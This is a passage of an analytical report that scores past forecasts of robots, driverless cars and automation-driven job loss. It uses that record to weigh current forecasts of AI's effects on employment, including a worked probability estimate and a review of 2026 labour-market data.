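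The advantage of numerical methods is also uncertain. Mullins found that forecasts from numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those from experts 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. The trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates differed by more than those of the two methods: 68% for NASA's, 43% for the United Nations' forecasts of city growth and 20% for the UN food agency's.

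The subject of a forecast made a more consistent difference. Kott and Perconti's judges gave an average score of 0.87 to predictions about collecting and processing information and 0.65 to those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar gap and suggested that computers had been easier to forecast because computing costs were falling steadily, a trend already visible in 1967. Developers of driverless cars could not assume their technology would be as easy to forecast, since their software has to work in a moving vehicle among people.

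### Confidence, and the case against scoring

The futurists Kahn and Wiener, whose 100 predictions Albright scored, were also far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that the innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) concludes, with some hesitation over the wording, that they expected 90% to 95% of the predictions to come true. If they had given each prediction a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

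Muehlhauser doubts that such studies can show which methods work. Forecasters seldom expected anyone to check their predictions, so they had little reason to aim for accuracy. They also weren't randomly assigned to methods, so a method may look good only because it had easier questions or better forecasters. Mullins and Fye et al. compared their results with random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds that comparison unconvincing.

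These are good reasons not to rank methods by a few percentage points, but anyone can still score a forecast that gives a date and a quantity, such as 150,000 American robots by 1990. The job forecasts support Muehlhauser more strongly, because the most famous ones, including the 47% and the 75 million, cannot be scored.

### A tournament on vehicle technology

A forecasting tournament avoids several of these problems because everyone answers the same precisely worded questions with probabilities. From July 2017 to August 2018, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Good Judgment, a company that builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, ran a tournament on electric and driverless cars. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions and could revise them as news came in.

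Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd favoured the right answer on 15 of the 17 questions by the time each one closed. But this is an easy test, because many of the answers were nearly known by then. For example, forecasters in June have most of the sales figures they need to predict how many cars a company will deliver by July.

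The crowd's opening forecasts are a harder test, and it did badly on them. It initially favoured the right answer on four questions and the wrong answer on ten, and was split on the other three. All ten wrong answers were too optimistic about the technology. The table shows seven of the eight questions about driverless cars.

| Question | Crowd's early forecast | Crowd's late forecast | Outcome |
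|---|---|---|---|
| Will Waymo open a driverless service by July 2018? | 75% yes | 15% yes | Yes |
| Will General Motors test a car in New York City by April 2018? | 70% yes | Near 0% | No |
| How many firms will hold California permits for testing without a driver in July 2018? | 70% for one to three | 93% for none | None |
| How many crashes will firms report to California in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than 10 | About 60% for 20 to 29 | 26 |
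| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 system by July 2018? | Near 0% | 0% | No |
| Will the president sign a law allowing more exemptions for driverless cars by 2018? | 30% yes | Near 0% | No |
| Will Uber settle Waymo's lawsuit over trade secrets, or lose it? | 75% yes | 75% yes | Yes |

The crowd's worst late forecast was about Waymo. Many forecasters became sceptical in early 2018, citing legal liability and public distrust, and for over a month the crowd put the chance of a qualifying service at 15%. The question closed as "yes" because its rules allowed a service for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, with an employee in the car but not in the driver's seat. The sceptics were right by the stricter standard of a service open to anyone, which Waymo launched in October 2020.

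Some of the optimism came from Tesla's own target for the Model 3, which was to deliver 100,000 to 200,000 cars in the second half of 2017 alone. Forecasters asked about deliveries by July 2018 at first expected between 50,000 and 200,000, and Tesla delivered about 28,400. They dropped their high estimates only after Tesla published very poor production figures. On a follow-up question about deliveries, they relied on a website that estimated production rather than deliveries, and stayed wrong until the end.

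There is some sign of individual skill. Three of the ten best forecasters had also been in the top ten of Wharton's first tournament in 2016. Only 143 people took part in both, but two top tens picked at random from that many people would very rarely share three names. The best forecasters each answered between 11 and 17 questions with horizons of a year or less, though, so we can't tell from the tournament whether they would forecast 2030 well.

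### Prediction platforms

Public forecasting websites have kept asking about driverless cars, but few of their resolved questions test foresight:

- Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* asked about the end of 2025. The final crowd forecast gave 83% to "6 or 7", which was correct. Brooks counted five cities, but the question treated San Jose as separate from San Francisco. Only 24 people took part.
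- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record* (2022) covered a single month. The crowd of 76 gave 32% to the correct answer, 10 to 14 crashes, and 41% to 15 to 19. On Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, that scores 0.67, a little better than the 0.80 for giving all five answers equal chances.
- Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024. The answer was no, and the crowd finished at 1%. Zoox opened its service there about 15 months after the deadline.
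- Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) asked about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour. The crowd again finished at 1%, correctly. Its score over the question's whole life was 82, on a scale where 0 equals always saying 50% and 100 is perfect. That is equivalent to giving the right answer a chance of about 88% throughout, so the crowd was confident early as well.

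These crowds were good at recognising that something would not happen within a year or so. Long-range questions are harder to score because those about slower events stay open. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that 7 of 41 questions asking for a date had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Those seven make the crowd look too pessimistic because events that take longer than expected could not yet be among them. Of all 41 questions, the crowd had given four a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by the time of the study, and one did, about as many as it expected.

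### Three explanations of error

Financial interest explains only part of why forecasts are exaggerated, though it is the most popular explanation. Companies expected driverless cars only about two years sooner than outsiders did, and both groups were too early. NHTSA had no financial interest in airbags when it overestimated their benefits, and Wharton's forecasters had no obvious stake in most of their questions. A company's interest can also influence outsiders' forecasts, because outsiders who lack their own data start from the company's target, as Wharton's forecasters did with Tesla's.

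Confusing what a technology can do with how quickly people will adopt it explains the errors in job forecasts better than the errors in car forecasts. Software that reads scans arrived roughly when Hinton expected, but hospitals hired more radiologists. Factories in the 1980s could buy robots that worked, but they bought far fewer than analysts predicted. Employers in the WEF's surveys made the same mistake about their own firms. Ford, Volvo and General Motors, however, were wrong about the technology itself, and had no finished driverless car for customers to buy. Forecasts of driverless cars' share of the fleet made both mistakes, because they started from a date that was too early and then assumed quick adoption.

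How far ahead forecasters looked explains the least about their accuracy. Musk's forecasts for one or two years ahead were among the worst in the record, while Templeton's date for London, thirteen years ahead, may turn out to be only a few years off. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon in its own predictions. The 1,345 it could score by March 2022 had a Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than chance. Only 13% of its predictions were for four or more years ahead, so this is weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. People also choose which long-range questions to answer, and may pick the easier ones.

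The kind of evidence behind a forecast is a better guide to its accuracy than any of these three. NHTSA had real crashes to study when it forecast the effects of stability control, but few when it forecast those of airbags. The BLS did best on office and factory work, where it could draw on decades of steady change.

A short run of data is not enough, though. Hunt and Hunt's robot forecast was too high because it extended a few years of rapid sales and gave too little weight to the slower spread of numerically controlled machine tools. But a forecast based only on the growth rate of those tools in the mid- and late 1970s would have been too low. It would have put 16,000 to 23,000 robots in the country by 1990, about half the actual number or less. A growth rate between the two would have given a better forecast.

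### Calibrated or only cautious

Most forecasts in this field are too early, so a sceptic's good record may show only caution. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% accuracy and attributes it to betting against other people's bad predictions and making very conservative ones of his own. A forecaster with a perfect score could probably have made more informative predictions.

Brooks passes this test better than Caplan. He gave no probabilities, but a "no earlier than" date implies that the event is unlikely before then. If he was 90% sure of each of his 17 forecasts of this kind about cars, we should expect one or two to fail. Two have failed on a plain reading, and some of the dates are still ahead. His confidence therefore seems to have been about right or slightly too high, although 17 related forecasts can't show whether 90% or 80% confidence was justified. One of the two failed dates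 was at least eight years too late. Zoox's 2022 estimate and the International Transport Forum's baseline scenario for trucks were also too slow.

Hunt and Hunt's scepticism was more useful because they put a number on it. They were right that others were exaggerating, but their number made it possible to learn that careful forecasters had overestimated robots too.

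## What the record implies for forecasts of AI's effects

Like forecasts about robots and driverless cars, forecasts of AI's effects on work combine estimates of when the technology will arrive, how much employers will use it and how many jobs it will remove. Today's forecasters disagree about all three, most strongly about job losses.

### Current forecasts

The best-known warning came on 28 May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years (between May 2026 and May 2030). "Could" carries no probability, so strictly no outcome can refute the warning. If it is treated as a point forecast, it will be met if US unemployment reaches 10% by May 2030, and will be a near miss if that happens after that but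 by late 2031.

In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, surveyed a panel of forecasters. Their average forecast for the unemployment rate was 4.29% in July 2026 and 4.38% in June 2027. About 167 million Americans are in the labour force, so a rise in unemployment from 4.3% to 10% would put about 9.5 million more people out of work.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach certain capabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down by a lot. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work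 would arrive before 2028. Like Ayres and Miller's survey of what robots could do, these forecasts don't estimate how many employers would use the technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, took a contrary view on the same day. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Their thesis identifies what will slow AI's effects but gives no dates, so the only way to test it is to measure how long employers take to change a job after AI can do it.

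*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The table gives the median economist's forecast for 2030. "Rapid progress" means that AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks by then.

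| | Early 2025 | 2030, all things considered | 2030, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20% | 21% | 21% |

Some of the fall in the first row comes from an ageing population. The economists expect 61.5% even if AI progress is slow. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by 2.2 points, or about 6 million of 270 million adults.

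On average the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. That may well be too low, but even if they were certain of rapid progress, they would expect 6% unemployment in 2030, compared with Amodei's 10% to 20%. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would exist.

The institute also runs a standing panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its median member expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Employers also expect growth. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December, they forecast 89 million more jobs by 2032, though nobody has been able to check such totals in earlier editions.

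### Working one forecast through the links

A reader can use the record to decide how much weight to give Amodei's warning. The first step is to turn it into an event that a scorer could check: by the end of May 2030, the United States has half as many entry-level white-collar jobs as in May 2025. The second is to split the event into links and give each a probability that assumes the links before it hold:

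chance of the event = chance that AI can do the work × chance that employers use it, if it can × chance that the jobs go, if they do

The total effect, the fourth link, is the product. The probabilities below are assumptions, and readers should replace them with their own.

I assume a 0.8 probability that, by the end of 2027, AI can do most of a typical entry-level office job for less than the worker costs. The best comparison is with earlier forecasts of what software could do on a screen. Hinton's forecast for software that reads scans came true roughly on time, and recent panels of forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Carmakers' dates for self-driving cars are a worse guide because a car has to work safely in traffic.

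We assume a 0.4 probability that, if AI can do the work, employers will use it for most such jobs by May 2030. We base this on how employers' own plans have turned out. In the World Economic Forum's surveys, employers expected machines' share of the work to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by five, about 40% of the expected increase. American factories also bought fewer robots in the 1980s than even the cautious forecasters expected. The 40% is a share of an increase, not a probability, but both cases suggest a probability below one half.

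**Effect.** The assumed probability that half the jobs disappear, if employers do use AI this way, is 0.3. The number of radiologists rose after AI could read scans, and the number of bank tellers rose for decades after cash machines appeared. Telemarketers lost half their jobs in five years, but such collapses are rare. The 81 American occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 lost 4.4 million in all, so they had at most 9.8 million to begin with (4.4 / 0.45). That is under 9% of all jobs in 1999, and the losses took 19 years. But few of those occupations faced machines that could do most of the work at most employers, which is the condition assumed here.

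The chance is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096, or about 10%.

The third step is to widen the range, because past forecasters, such as Kahn and Wiener, were usually too sure of themselves.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Employers use it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The jobs go | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The bottom row runs from 1% to 40%, which is wide but still informative. Anyone who thinks Amodei's outcome is more likely than not must have estimates near or above the top of the range for every link.

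If AI were certain to be able to do the work by the end of 2027 and the other assumptions stayed the same, the estimate would rise only from 10% to 12%. Raising the chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.8 would double it to 19%, as would doubling the third number. Most public argument about AI is about when it will be able to do the work, the assumption with the least room to change the estimate.

A late arrival would be a bigger problem for the forecast, because it would leave employers less time than they need. When the AI Futures Project published its update, the end of 2027 was 1.1 years away. If the AI that forecasters expected by then took three times as long, it would arrive in spring 2030, a few weeks before Amodei's deadline.

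The first problem with this multiplication is that the links depend on each other, since much better AI is easier to adopt and leaves less for people to do. Suppose the 0.8 consists of a 0.4 chance of very strong AI and a 0.4 chance of AI that can only just do the work. With very strong AI, the chances of adoption and job loss are 0.6 and 0.5. With the weaker kind, they are 0.2 and 0.1. The simple averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the result is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.128, a third higher than 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096. Very strong AI accounts for three-quarters of the cases in which employers adopt AI, so the chance of job loss after adoption is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

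The other mistake is to keep adding conditions. A sceptic who adds two more and gives each a seemingly generous probability of 0.8 cuts the estimate from 9.6% to 6.1%, although the first three probabilities may already reflect those conditions.

The result also depends heavily on how extreme the claim is. For a loss of one-fifth of entry-level jobs, a reader might put adoption at 0.6 and job loss at 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Rejecting the famous number therefore doesn't justify expecting no effect.

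### Why AI might not follow the record

Cars and robots spread slowly partly because they are expensive and last for years. At normal sales rates, replacing America's cars takes more than 13 years, whereas an employer can give every office worker an AI system in a day. AI has spread much faster than factory robots or braking devices did. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. Nearly half of American workers use it on the job, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026).

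Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve, whereas they overestimated the speed of change in almost everything else in this report. The best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

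| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95 (0.977²), close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, and a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence.

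The same people who underestimated software were too optimistic about climate technology, which relies on equipment that someone has to build and pay for. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50.

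On the questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but there was no evidence that it beat that rule either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so a good general forecasting record gave no overall advantage on AI questions.

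A later forecast also looks too cautious. In *Wave 2* (2025) of LEAP, the institute's standing panel, the median of 277 experts' forecasts was a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

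Even the AI Futures Project was surprised by how much AI seemed to be speeding up progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

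Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July their estimate was nearer 75%. At those speeds, an advance that the scenario placed a year ahead takes 16 to 18 months, or 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as forecast. Most of the carmakers' dates missed by much more. So far, the best-known enthusiasts have somewhat overestimated the pace of capability gains, but general panels have underestimated it by far more.

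Some of the case for 2027 now rests on short trends. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several recent trends, including how much work AI does inside Anthropic and how much faster staff say it makes them, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but it led Hunt and Hunt to expect too many robots in 1990, because a few years of fast growth did not last.

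### The slow link

As the previous section explained, most job forecasts went wrong on adoption, while forecasts about driverless cars went wrong because the technology itself was late. People often argue that errors about capability matter less than they seem because capability rarely held automation back. That is true of most job forecasts, but not of forecasts about driverless cars.

Economists in the Karger survey gave similar reasons for expecting little change by 2030. They most often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips.

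Counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as one whose job has changed completely. If half of all workers use AI in a fifth of their hours, it assists with 10% of working time. Murphy and colleagues report that their median expert expects 18% by 2030. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it would save 0.18 × 0.25 = 4.5% of all working time. Employers would then decide whether to cut staff or do more. These experts underestimated AI's abilities, so 18% may be too low, but even if the share were twice as high, the saving would be only 9%.

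The reply is weakest if AI can carry out its own adoption. An AI agent may be able to rewrite a firm's software, move its records and train its staff, whereas a robot cannot redesign the factory around itself. No case in this record involved such an agent, so there is no reference class for it, and a reader who expects one by 2028 has reason to put adoption well above 0.4. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles to adoption. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones, and running an organisation is mostly open-ended. Their evidence is a test in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

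### What the 2026 job data show

So far the national totals do not match Amodei's forecast. American employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to GPA. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) saw as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Both can be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

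The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

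A 19% gap in employment between more and less exposed jobs can partly reflect growth in the less exposed jobs, so employment in the exposed jobs may have fallen by less than 19%. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed jobs grew by 10%, to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would be 110 × 0.81 = 89, a fall of 11%.

In 2025 the team had put the gap at 13%. If it kept widening by six points a year, it would reach about 42% by May 2030, which is not far from Amodei's "half". This projection only extends a straight line through two estimates, and it covers one age group in the exposed occupations, not all entry-level office work. Still, it makes Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs look much less far-fetched than his warning about unemployment.

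The study can't show that AI caused the gap. Like the tests of Frey and Osborne's scores, it compares occupations by how exposed they are, and these may also differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young people in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November that year, so something else probably started the decline. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that tested the cause more directly. It found a similar fall in early-career jobs, but the fall wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI.

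The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (autumn 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American result despite France's very different labour law, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But hiring changes before headcount does, so the study can't show whether the jobs are disappearing or only being filled more slowly.

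Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the job market was weak for all young workers, at least in Canada, though AI could also have had a smaller effect.

The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Averages across all ages would hide a loss that fell mainly on people in their early twenties, so this finding doesn't contradict the payroll data. The same thing happened at the German factories that installed robots, where existing workers stayed and young people found fewer openings.

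In late November, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects in America may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Like Leontief and Duchin's estimates in the millions, a count of missing jobs compares the actual economy with a hypothetical one, so it depends on the trend the analyst assumes. If Irwin and Brown are right about hiring, though, the unemployment rate is a poor early test of Amodei's forecast, because a graduate who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed.

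Job losses may also come in bursts. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, but finds that companies have historically concentrated automation layoffs in downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared, so none of the American studies could have detected this pattern. In the next recession, it will be harder to separate jobs lost to AI from those that any recession would destroy.
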